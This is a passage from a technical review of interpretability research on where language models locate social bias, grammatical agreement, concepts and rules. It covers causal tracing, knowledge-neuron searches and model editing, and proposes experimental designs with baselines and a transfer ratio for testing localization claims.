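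In Llama3-8B, the gender score fell from 72.3% to 49.2%, but that measure of language ability also dropped by 13.4 points. The improvement carried over to CrowS-Pairs, where the gender score fell from 62.5% to 52.4%. Editing the upper layers can thus remove most of a measured preference even when tracing identifies the lower layers as its source, much as edits to facts succeed at many layers.

Adiga and colleagues reduced attention to the favoured person while the model ran, without changing its weights. They ranked the layers by attention to that person. In GPT-J, reducing it in the three highest-ranked layers worked better than in random or lower-ranked layers. This result follows partly from the method, because the highest-ranked layers had the most attention to remove. They also chose the strength of the reduction for each prompt by finding the value that made the two answers most nearly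 equal, so some improvement on that measure was almost certain. Perplexity rose by only 0.82% on average.

They also define bias very broadly, as any preference between the two people, whether or not it matches a stereotype. A model that always chose the second person mentioned would therefore appear biased, and the layers they found would help explain that tendency rather than a belief about older people.

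### Race, nationality and instruction-tuned models

Most of these experiments concern gender and occupations, but the early effect also appears for race. In GPT-2 medium, Xu and colleagues found that MLPs mattered more than attention in layers 0 to 5 for gender and 0 to 10 for race. Adiga and colleagues found high attention around layer 20 of GPT-J for both age and nationality questions. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that nationality and gender biases in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 depend mostly on certain connections and layers.

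Such circuits may not be stable. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) studied the tendency to favour "us" over "them" in four models up to Llama-3 8B. It found that the important connections changed with fine-tuning and with how the prompt was corrupted. These connections also overlap with those that support general language ability, which makes it harder to remove the bias without harming that ability.

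Wording can carry social information without naming a group. *It's How You Ask* (2026) replaced the hidden states of prompts written in a style associated with women with those of equivalent prompts in a style associated with men. Replacements in layers 0 to 7 had the strongest effects. The study measured any change in the model's next-word predictions, which includes harmless differences in style as well as bias.

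Yahia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. They traced gender, race and profession bias in base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They also put clean states from a base model into the noised run of its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa. If further training had reorganised how the model produces its preferences, states from one version should work poorly in the other.

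They conclude that this training largely preserves the causal pattern and only slightly changes the preferences. This makes findings from base models more relevant to chat models, but all the traced models are small. The test also scores prepared sentences rather than the models' own replies, so an instruction-tuned model may prefer a stereotyped sentence in the test but avoid the stereotype in conversation.

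An average score over several kinds of bias can be stable even when the scores for one kind are not. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seeds. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 percentage points, but scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Researchers who locate a rarely studied bias in one model therefore need to check that location in other models, including ones trained on the same data with different seeds.

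### What transfers from facts to bias

The best-supported finding is that social bias and facts share a pattern. In both, MLP layers have strong effects at the subject, which for bias is the occupation, and attention has strong effects at the last word. When Cai and colleagues held MLP outputs at their corrupted values, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, as they had for facts.

The depths match only roughly. Bias studies usually describe the effect at the occupation word as early, whereas the effect for facts in GPT-2 XL peaked in the middle layers. Short occupation words could explain part of this difference, as short subjects could for commonsense knowledge. Prompts about occupations also resemble triples, with a marked subject and an answer at the end. The pattern has less support for sentence pairs, which have been traced in fewer models.

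Stereotypes and facts may also have a similar origin in training. In OLMo 2 1B, Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. Models also preferred stereotyped wording more strongly when the words occurred together more often in the training text. Elazar and colleagues found that such counts influence factual answers too. A similar origin could explain why the same kinds of layers matter for both, but the model wouldn't have to use the same neurons.

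Evidence for shared components is much weaker, and the closest comparison is between stereotypical and factual gender. When Limisiewicz and colleagues edited LLaMA 7B, the influence of factual gender fell from 0.320 to 0.038, almost as completely as that of stereotypes. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the influence of factual gender fell by 37% and that of stereotypes by 45%. The model may use the same components for "actress" and "nurse", but the edit removed directions associated with "he", "she" and "they", so it would probably have reduced both influences even if they came from different components. Neither result shows whether the neurons that link nurses to women also help the model recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

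## Grammar, concepts and rules

Grammatical agreement has a right answer and a well-defined wrong one, unlike a stereotype. Two sentences that differ only in agreement, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", form a minimal pair. The benchmark BLiMP has 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Niu and colleagues used it to test whether the method for finding knowledge neurons also works for grammar.

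### Two neurons for grammatical number

Niu and colleagues took 283 combinations of determiner and noun, such as "those" and "horses", and put each into 1,000 sentences. They hid the determiner and searched BERT for the MLP neurons that contributed most to predicting it correctly. The search identified neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those", and neuron 2096 in layer 10 for most combinations with "this" or "that" (the paper's two tables give shares between 75% and 93%). It never identified the first neuron for singular combinations or the second for plural ones.

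Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural determiners less likely and most singular ones more likely. The effect extended to words that were not part of the search, such as "several", "both" and "every", as expected if the neuron represented number. But "scattered" also became less likely. That word appears more often with plural nouns but does not require them, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that only word co-occurrence can fully explain the pattern.

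They also chose the singular neuron partly by hand. Another neuron, in layer 11, was identified for at least 90% of the singular combinations, but also for 3% of those with "these". They excluded it because suppressing it did not affect singular and plural words differently.

Suppressing the number neurons rarely changed BERT's choice between a singular and a plural determiner. In the main test, BERT preferred the right one in 100% of pairs before the intervention and 94.8% after it. The drop was 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points in three variants with adjectives or irregular nouns. Probabilities can change a lot without changing which determiner is more likely. If "those" starts at 10% and "that" at 0.1%, halving the first and quadrupling the second still leaves "those" far more likely. Editing facts through their knowledge neurons also often fails. Niu and colleagues cite success rates from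 1.7% to 47.9%, depending on the model and dataset.

### How similar the results are to those for facts

To compare grammar with facts, Niu and colleagues measured how consistent the neurons' attribution scores were from prompt to prompt:

$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

Here *n* is the number of score patterns, each scaled to length 1, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the matrix they form. The result is 1 if all patterns are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

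| Model | Determiner-noun agreement | Facts (34 relations) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.80 |

Niu and colleagues emphasise that the scores for grammar in BERT fall within the range for facts, but that range is so wide that many other kinds of content would probably fit into it. In GPT-2, every type of agreement scored lower than every factual relation, so the similarity does not hold in all three models.

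The neurons for both kinds of content were mostly in BERT's top layers. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence against the older view that models process syntax in lower layers than meaning. But the search covers only the masked position, where effects tend to appear in late layers whatever the content.

The neurons also depend on which word BERT has to predict. BLiMP includes pairs in which the noun varies instead of the determiner, as in "that grocery store" and "that grocery stores". For these pairs, the search found 34 singular and 27 plural neurons in BERT, and neither of the two number neurons was among them. The grammatical rule is the same in both cases, so the number neurons seem to help BERT choose determiners rather than represent number wherever it matters.

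Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a different method and found far more overlap. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they compared hidden states at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of units that differed most. The units selected when the noun varied and those selected when the determiner varied overlapped by 86%. By the end of a sentence, a model has processed both words, so a unit can respond to the mismatch whichever word causes it. The knowledge-neuron search looks for neurons that make a particular word more likely, so both results can be right.

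Units for different kinds of agreement, such as determiner-noun and subject-verb agreement, overlapped by 15% to 23%, but they overlapped with units for other grammatical phenomena by only 6% to 8%. Some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words in general, because agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that responded to grammatical but odd word substitutions. Ablating the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units. The effect ranged from 0.8% in DeepSeek's model to 20.9% in Gemma.

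### Tracing agreement

Niu and colleagues also used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. They could not identify the two sites reported for facts (MLP layers at the end of the subject and attention at the end of the prompt) for either determiner-noun or subject-verb agreement. For subject-verb agreement, MLP effects were strongest in layers 30 to 35, after the layers where attention effects were strongest, at around layer 25.

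Many individual facts also lacked the two sites. The average for people's places of birth did show them, but it also had a weaker MLP effect at the end of the prompt. Niu and colleagues therefore consider the two-site pattern unstable and don't treat it as a difference between facts and grammar.

The agreement results are hard to interpret because some of the probabilities are tiny. After "Rebecca was criticizing these good", the experiment measured the probability of "documentaries", which was only about 0.00006 even after the best restoration. The context doesn't favor that noun over thousands of other plurals. Comparing "documentaries" with "documentary", or all plural nouns with all singular ones, would measure grammatical number more directly. The example "The key to the cabinets is" is more informative, since the probability of "is" reached about 0.3. But the average effects for subject-verb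 agreement were again only a few millionths. The missing pattern is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 XL handles agreement differently from facts.

### Synonyms and reversed relations

If an edit changes a model's knowledge, the new fact should still hold when the answer is expressed differently. Niu and colleagues tested this with ROME in two ways. In the synonym test, they edited a person's field of work, for example changing Anaxagoras's from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether "linguist" became more probable than "philosopher". In the symmetry test, they changed the capital of Canada to Rome and checked whether "Canada" became more probable than "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". They also tested capitals in the opposite direction. The table shows how often the new answer was more probable than the old one.

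| Edited relation | Items | GPT-2 XL, edited prompt | GPT-2 XL, new test | LLaMA-2 7B, edited prompt | LLaMA-2 7B, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work (synonym) | 568 | 99.8% | 52.4% | 100% | 58.4% |
| "Ottawa is the capital of" (symmetry) | 234 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 100% | 33.4% |
| "The capital of Canada is" (symmetry) | 703 | 99.8% | 25.2% | 100% | 33.6% |

ROME's design explains much of the failure on symmetry. The edit takes effect when the vector for "Canada" reaches the edited layer, and the prompt "Rome is the capital of" does not contain "Canada". The low score therefore shows only that the edit works in one direction. The scoring is also strict, because the edit does not imply that Rome is no longer the capital of Italy.

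The synonym test is fairer because the prompt still names the same person. A model that had learned Anaxagoras's new field should call him a linguist, but GPT-2 XL still gave the old occupation in almost half of cases.

An edit to grammar was similarly narrow. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to follow "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also used "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used "are" when the subject was "pilots". The edit had linked "is" to "authors" without changing the agreement rule.

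Newer editing methods have the same kind of problem. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the paper's example, the edit changes the mother language of Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited models also answered "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". When the edit itself stated that her mother language was not English, they still answered "English" to the positive prompt. All nine methods also did significantly worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits merely link the name to the new word. A model may also overlook "not" when asked about facts from its original training, so comparing the results with those for unedited facts would make the negation test more informative.

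### A shared mechanism or word association

A method developed on facts also finds neurons for grammar. The model may use the same mechanism for both, or the method may pick up word associations in any content. Niu and colleagues suggest that facts and grammar may share a mechanism that stores patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

The search can't show which explanation is right, because it ranks neurons by their influence on a word and keeps the highest-ranked ones. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) applied the same kind of scoring to how models spell out words, keeping the top 1% of neurons for each letter position. This rule returns neurons whether or not the model has a dedicated place for spelling.

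*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. It repeated the search on 20 factual prompts in a layer with 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. If those neurons stored the fact, one would expect the probability to fall. According to the paper, they have a large influence without holding facts because they push the model towards function words and control how information flows.

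Four of those eight neurons match, by layer and number, neurons that Niu and colleagues list for grammar in GPT-2, three for "himself" and one for singular verbs. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The search can therefore find the same neurons for facts and grammar, but if those neurons control the output in general, the overlap is not evidence of a shared store of knowledge.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* identified circuits for ten tasks, including subject-verb agreement and naming capitals, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It divided the tasks into formal ones, which concern the form of language, and functional ones, which require facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the fraction of their combined connections that appeared in both. The median overlap was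 0.11 between formal and functional tasks and 0.15 between two formal tasks.

The study also ran each circuit on the other tasks. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduced the model's performance. When circuits from formal tasks were run on functional tasks, and vice versa, the median scores were 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other, compared with 0.11 between formal tasks. These results make it unlikely that one detailed mechanism handles both grammar and facts, although all the circuits pass through the same MLP layers.

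An experiment with invented nouns could test the association explanation. The circuit study tested plurals with words such as "trult" because a model can't have seen them with particular determiners. If suppressing BERT's plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" before "trults" as much as before "horses", past co-occurrence with the noun could not explain the effect. The "-s" ending might still act as a cue, so the test should include invented irregular plurals introduced in the context, such as "one trult, two trelt". The equivalent test for facts would use people whose names appear most often with a city other than their birthplace.

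To show that facts and agreement share a mechanism, researchers would also need to find that suppressing the neurons found for either one impairs the other but leaves fixed phrases such as "fish and chips" largely intact. If all three were impaired equally, the neurons would be ones that help predict words in general.

### Facts grouped by concept

Concepts connect many facts. For example, someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has feathers. *Beyond Individual Facts* (Burger, Hu and Le, 2024) investigated whether GPT-2 processes facts about related concepts in similar layers.

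Burger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about 122,000 statements on 34 concepts. Fourteen concepts are levels of biological classification, from the American crow and the domestic dog up to all organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The other 20 are parts of a whole: 11 organ systems of the human body and nine systems of a car. They used causal tracing on the statements that the model completed correctly, which for GPT-2 XL were 20% to 23%. The table shows where MLP effects at the subject's last token were strongest in GPT-2 XL. The correlations measure how closely the ranking of layers by effect agrees between two sets of statements.

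| Group | Strongest MLP layer | Average correlation within the group | Correlation with ordinary facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 4 to 16 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Dogs | 5 to 16 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Organ systems | 1 to 14 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Car systems | 0 to 5 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary facts | 17 | | |

Birds and dogs also correlated with each other at 0.79, more strongly than either did with organs or cars. Burger and colleagues conclude that related concepts involve similar layers, especially for taxonomy, but that individual concepts don't have distinct locations. Layer 5 was strongest for half of the 34 concepts. The crow family peaked at layer 16, while the next narrower and broader categories peaked at layers 4 and 5.

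The conclusion about related concepts depends on model size. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation between birds and cars was 0.91, the same as between birds and dogs.

The clearest difference, which is between all four groups and ordinary facts, may come from the type of sentence. The ordinary facts are mostly about particular people, places and companies, while the generated statements are mostly general claims about common nouns. Many of the generated statements also don't test knowledge of a hierarchy. One respiratory-system example is "Breathing efficiency varies with physical fitness", and a model can supply "fitness" after "physical" without knowing what belongs to the respiratory system. The study therefore compares facts grouped by topic more than it locates taxonomic or part-whole knowledge.

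Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether models use a hierarchy of categories. They asked questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. Because "daxable" is an invented word, the models can't rely on having seen it with "corgis". Four instruction-tuned models gave the right answer for 79% to 90% of 4,032 pairs of categories, half of which were related by taxonomy.

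The models were also more likely to extend the property to similar things, whether or not they belonged to the category. Their preference for "yes" correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure based on human judgements. Rodriguez and colleagues then searched the hidden states for directions that controlled the answer, and the directions they found reflected both taxonomy and similarity. So a location found with such questions can't be attributed to taxonomic knowledge alone.

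This also affects how researchers evaluate edits to concepts. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen present a benchmark with 976 edits to a subject's category and 11,120 multiple-choice questions about what follows from them. If a model learns that a korat is a cat, it should infer that a korat has claws. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that such tests base the correct answers on the new category, regardless of how similar the subject is to other members of that category.

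### One rule in three forms

Wang and colleagues traced 200 mathematics and physics rules in four models, treating each rule's formula, description and worked instance separately. For the geometric mean, they prompted the models for the formula for *a* and *b*, a description, and the mean of 3, 9 and 27. They always added noise to the subject, "geometric mean", and the strongest effects were at its last token.

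| Model | Formula and description | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Layers 3–5 | Layers 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Layers 7–9 | Layers 15–16 |

The order is the same in all four models, which makes the finding more convincing. However, the 1,000 samples the study reports per form are five copies of the same 200 rules, so the evidence covers only 200 distinct examples.

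Wang and colleagues suggest that early layers handle concepts and symbols, while middle layers contribute more to calculation. The prompts also differ in other ways, since an instance contains specific numbers and its answer is a number. An experimenter could separate these explanations by tracing prompts that contain the same numbers but ask only for the formula.

The editing experiment replaced each rule with a false one, such as defining the geometric mean as √(*a* + *b*). The new method, DMLE, edits early layers to change the formula and description, and separately edits middle layers to change the instance. The experiment measured whether the model applied the false rule to new numbers and whether its answers were consistent across the three forms. DMLE beat the strongest competing method by an average of 13.9 percentage points on new numbers and 50.2 on consistency.

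Choosing the layers accounted for less than half of DMLE's gain in consistency. DMLE edited all three forms, while the competing methods edited one form at a time. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that edited all three forms separately in the same fixed block of layers.

| Model | Edit | New numbers | Consistency across forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.9% | 19.6% |
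| Qwen2-7B | All three forms, fixed layers | 50.6% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | All three forms, layers chosen by tracing (DMLE) | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MEMIT, one form at a time | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | All three forms, fixed layers | 35.5% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | All three forms, layers chosen by tracing (DMLE) | 41.2% | 45.9% |

In Qwen2-7B, editing all three forms accounts for 63 of the 68 points by which DMLE exceeds MEMIT on consistency. The choice of layers mattered more for new numbers, where DMLE scored 14 points higher than the version with fixed layers. This doesn't confirm the traced locations, though, because spreading the edits over two groups of layers might help simply by making them interfere less with one another. Wang and colleagues didn't try the opposite assignment, with instances in early layers and formulas in middle ones.

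The edits also affected other rules. After the edit to the geometric mean, GPT-J responded to a prompt about the arithmetic mean with "The geometric mean of a and b is". DMLE scored between 34% and 52% on leaving other knowledge unchanged.

The tracing results suggest that one rule can have several locations, depending on how the prompt expresses it. The neurons found for agreement in BERT also depend on whether the noun or the determiner is hidden, and even a single fact can have different locations when the format changes. With rules, however, the different forms may also require different knowledge. Before any edit, GPT-J correctly described the geometric mean as the square root of the product, but it gave the formula as *a* × *b* and the geometric mean of 12 and 13 as 156. The tracing procedure did not filter out rules that a model gets wrong, so it may have traced some answers that the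 model would not have given.

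## How to test whether a location claim holds beyond triples

Most studies of commonsense, bias, grammar and rules differed from the triple studies in more than the type of knowledge. To isolate the effect of knowledge type on location, a study needs a precise claim, comparable relations, more than one task format and suitable baselines. None of the experiments described so far combines all four.

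### Stating a claim that a result could refute

The claim "MLP layers store knowledge" is too vague to test. An experimenter has to decide whether the claim is about shared components, a shared pattern or a shared method, and then list the knowledge types, formats and models it covers. A testable claim would be that, in one model, the MLP neurons that matter most for encyclopedic facts also matter for commonsense knowledge about everyday objects. Bean and colleagues similarly advise benchmark developers to define the scope of what they measure and acknowledge what they leave out.

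The experimenter should also say in advance which result would refute the claim.

| Claim about facts and commonsense | Measurement | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | Accuracy lost on commonsense after ablating components found on facts | No greater loss than after ablating random components |
| Shared pattern | Depth and token position of the strongest effects for each relation | For most commonsense relations, the strongest effects lie outside the range found for facts |
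| Shared method | Accuracy lost on commonsense after ablating components that the same search finds on commonsense | No greater loss than after ablating random components |

A result supports a claim only if the result would be less likely if the claim were false. Kaur (2026) applies this to safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about whether a given model is safe. Overlap between circuits made of whole MLP layers has the same weakness, because such circuits overlap even for unrelated tasks.

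Experimenters also need to fix numerical thresholds before the experiment, because choosing them afterwards could let them choose how many mechanisms to report. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. For each subtask, Sun ranked gemma-2-2b's roughly 79,000 connections by how much ablating them changed the output, then grouped subtasks with similar rankings. When the required correlation between rankings was 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one group. At 0.6 they formed about five groups, and as the threshold approached 1, each subtask formed its own group.

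### Choosing comparable relations

A handful of relations can't represent a type of knowledge, because relations of the same type behave very differently. For example, the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues worked well for largest cities but rarely for company CEOs.

Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed took all their items from readily accessible datasets, and another 27.0% took some. They recommend random or stratified sampling instead. For a study of location, stratified sampling would mean listing candidate relations for each knowledge type, grouping them by the properties in the table, and drawing some from every group.

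| Property to match | Reason |
|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | Ablation can only remove accuracy that the model had, and tracing shows little when accuracy is near chance |
| Number of valid answers | When many answers are acceptable, each one starts with a low probability |
| Frequency of the answers in training text | A model can guess common answers without knowing the item |
| Kind of subject | Names often have several tokens and pick out one person or thing, while common nouns are usually shorter and more general |

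For example, an experimenter could compare the continent an animal comes from, an encyclopedic fact, with the room a household object belongs in, a commonsense one. Both relations have common nouns as subjects and about six familiar answers. If the model also answers both equally well, a difference in where the two are located in the model is more likely to come from the type of knowledge.

Matching biases the sample towards commonsense relations that resemble triples. It would probably exclude "People eat", which has too many answers. A second, unmatched sample from each type would show whether the result also holds for the relations that matching excludes. The experimenter could then use regression to adjust for the four properties, though this works only if the types overlap somewhat on them.

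Stereotypes have no right answer, so the experimenter can't match relations on accuracy, but could match them on how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. The bias category would also need many more relations than the seven in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset.

### Crossing knowledge type with task format

In a crossed design, every knowledge type appears in every task format. The experimenter locates components in one combination of type and format and tests them in the others. The table shows this for components found on facts in completion format.

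| Tested on | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Other factual relations, completion | Only the relations |
| Factual relations, true/false | The format |
| Commonsense relations, completion | The knowledge type |
| Commonsense relations, true/false | The format and the knowledge type |

The second and third rows separate the effects of format and knowledge type, which Gupta and colleagues changed at the same time.

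The reasoning comes from the social sciences. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), several tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). If a model has components for commonsense, those found with completion prompts should also matter for commonsense in true/false format, and more than they do for facts in completion format. If they matter more for the facts, the search has mostly found components for completing sentences.

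The relations used for testing must not appear in the search. Otherwise, components could pass the test because they promote the answers of one familiar relation, such as the names of continents. Searching for a single circuit on pooled facts and commonsense is also a mistake, because one circuit can work on two tasks that the model handles differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this in Llama-3.1-8B with addition and a task that requires remembering which object is in which box. The circuit found for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition, where 1 means that a circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks still scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 55% were shared only with the box circuit, 15% only with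 the addition circuit, and 28% with both.

Some combinations of knowledge type and test format make little sense. Asking a model whether it is true that nurses are women tests what it will state, which may differ from its preference for "she" after "The nurse said that". It is better to leave such a combination untested and limit the claim accordingly than to substitute a question that measures something else.

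### Baselines and the transfer ratio

Suppose an experimenter ablates the components identified using facts, and accuracy on commonsense falls by 12 percentage points. That drop is hard to interpret without comparing it to the drop from ablating the same number of random components, and to the drop from ablating components identified using commonsense relations that are not in the test.

In this invented example, random components cost 4 points and commonsense's own components cost 40. The transfer ratio compares the losses after subtracting the effect of random damage:

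$$T = \frac{L_{\text{facts}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{own}} - L_{\text{random}}} = \frac{12 - 4}{40 - 4} \approx 0.22$$

A ratio of 0 means that the components found on facts matter no more for commonsense than random ones do, and a ratio of 1 means that they matter as much as the components found on commonsense. A ratio of 0.22 indicates some transfer, but most of the effect that ablation can have on commonsense depends on other components.

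Without the random baseline, the ratio would be 0.30. The second baseline, the loss from commonsense's own components, is needed to judge whether 12 points is a large loss. It also makes formats easier to compare, because the possible loss depends on the format. A model that answers 90% of items correctly loses only 40 points when it falls to chance in true/false format, but it can lose nearly all 90 in completion format.

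The ratio becomes unreliable when the two baselines are close together. If the loss is 6 points for commonsense's own components and 4 for random ones, a one-point change in the third loss changes the ratio by 0.5. The experimenter should report all three losses and set a minimum gap between the baselines in advance.

Random components also need to resemble the ones they replace. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* draws random sets with the same number of components as the circuit and the same mix of attention heads and MLP layers. Random neurons should come from the same layers if the claim is about particular neurons, but from other layers if the claim is about the middle layers. Otherwise, they would share the property being tested.

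A high transfer ratio doesn't show that the shared components store knowledge. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. With one of its two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers reduced performance by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The transfer ratio between unrelated tasks would therefore often be close to 1, presumably because the circuits share general-purpose layers. For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A study of facts and commonsense should examine individual neurons and include a task that needs no stored knowledge, such as copying a word from the prompt. If ablating the "fact" components harms copying just as much, those components aren't specific to knowledge.

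Published results for factual questions already include the three numbers needed to compute the ratio. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, studied models that replace each MLP layer with many small blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They asked each question in 12 to 42 languages and looked for experts that the model used more when it answered correctly. They then switched off those experts, about 20 per question, and asked again.

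| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air, right answers lost | Qwen3-30B-A3B, right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Found for the same question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Transfer ratio between questions | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The ratio can be very low even between two factual questions, so a ratio of 0.05 from facts to commonsense with this method would not indicate a boundary between knowledge types. The right comparison is with the ratio from one group of factual relations to another. In the invented example, 0.22 would suggest a boundary if the ratio between factual groups were 0.9, but not if it were 0.25.

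The search by Bandarkar and colleagues also lowers the ratio, because it excludes experts that the model uses heavily for many questions. Like the masks of Elhelo and colleagues, this search avoids shared components, so it can't show how much the model shares. A study of transfer should leave out this kind of filter, or report results with and without it.

### Repeating the search on new wordings

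The third baseline repeats the search on paraphrased prompts. Suppose, in the invented example, that the experimenter searches for commonsense components again with reworded prompts, and ablating this new set lowers the score on the original prompts by 22 points instead of 40. Rewording alone then gives a ratio of (22 − 4)/(40 − 4), or 0.5, so the 0.22 for facts should be compared with 0.5 rather than 1.

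A change of wording can realistically cause large losses in performance. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, most of the 136 pairs of task variants had at least one circuit that failed on the other variant. The test counted a failure only when the shortfall was larger than resampling the test prompts could explain. The result depended on the task. Circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, but for only 28 of the 101 pairs of box-task variants.

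Overlap was a poor guide to which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. An experimenter should therefore run or ablate the components on the new prompts, not just count how many are the same. Transfer in only one direction was the most common outcome, so a full test would go from commonsense to facts as well as from facts to commonsense.

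Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found an even sharper split in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Since a task can have countless templates, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one comprehensive circuit for it.

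Paraphrasing doesn't always have such a strong effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on three small models and report an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased datasets. When they kept the wording and resampled the prompts, the average was 0.561. The two averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, the task Wu and colleagues use to illustrate the split. Méloux and colleagues also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which could hide differences between individual prompts.

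Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Their own circuits average well below that. Changing the search settings can alter a circuit even more than resampling the data. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some settings produced circuits that overlapped by less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit for the same task. The two search methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* produced circuits of heads and MLP layers that overlapped by 0.23 for the same task, while one of those methods gave an overlap of 0.56 between different tasks. An experimenter who used one method for facts and another for commonsense could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference in knowledge.

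Instability can also come from the model itself. When Sun tested gemma-2-2b on addition, problems with the longer number first fell into different groups from problems with the longer number second. Swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in some cases, although order doesn't affect a sum. If a search finds different components for two wordings of a commonsense question, and the model also answers them differently, the model may not have a single way of handling that knowledge.

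One method can guarantee that small changes to the prompts don't affect the result. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete prompts from the dataset at random, run an existing search on what remains, and repeat this many times. A component enters the circuit only if the search selects it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs. If the search rejects it equally often, they exclude it, and otherwise they leave the decision open. The decisions that they do make hold, with a chosen level of confidence, for any dataset that differs by at most *r* additions, deletions or replacements:

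$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Here $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each prompt, and the brackets mean rounding down. When $\tau$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ are both 0.9, *r* is 4. In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

A guarantee for four prompts doesn't cover a dataset in which every prompt has a new wording, let alone a new kind of knowledge. Anani and colleagues report experiments in which certified circuits in image models worked better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of images, but the guarantee doesn't imply this result. In a study of transfer, an experimenter could use certification to remove components that depend on a few particular prompts, then test the rest on commonsense knowledge.

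### Relations as the sample

A claim about a knowledge type is a claim about its relations, so the relations are the sample. Prompts that share a relation tend to give similar results, and adding more of them provides less new information than their number suggests. Treating them as independent is known as pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by the design effect:

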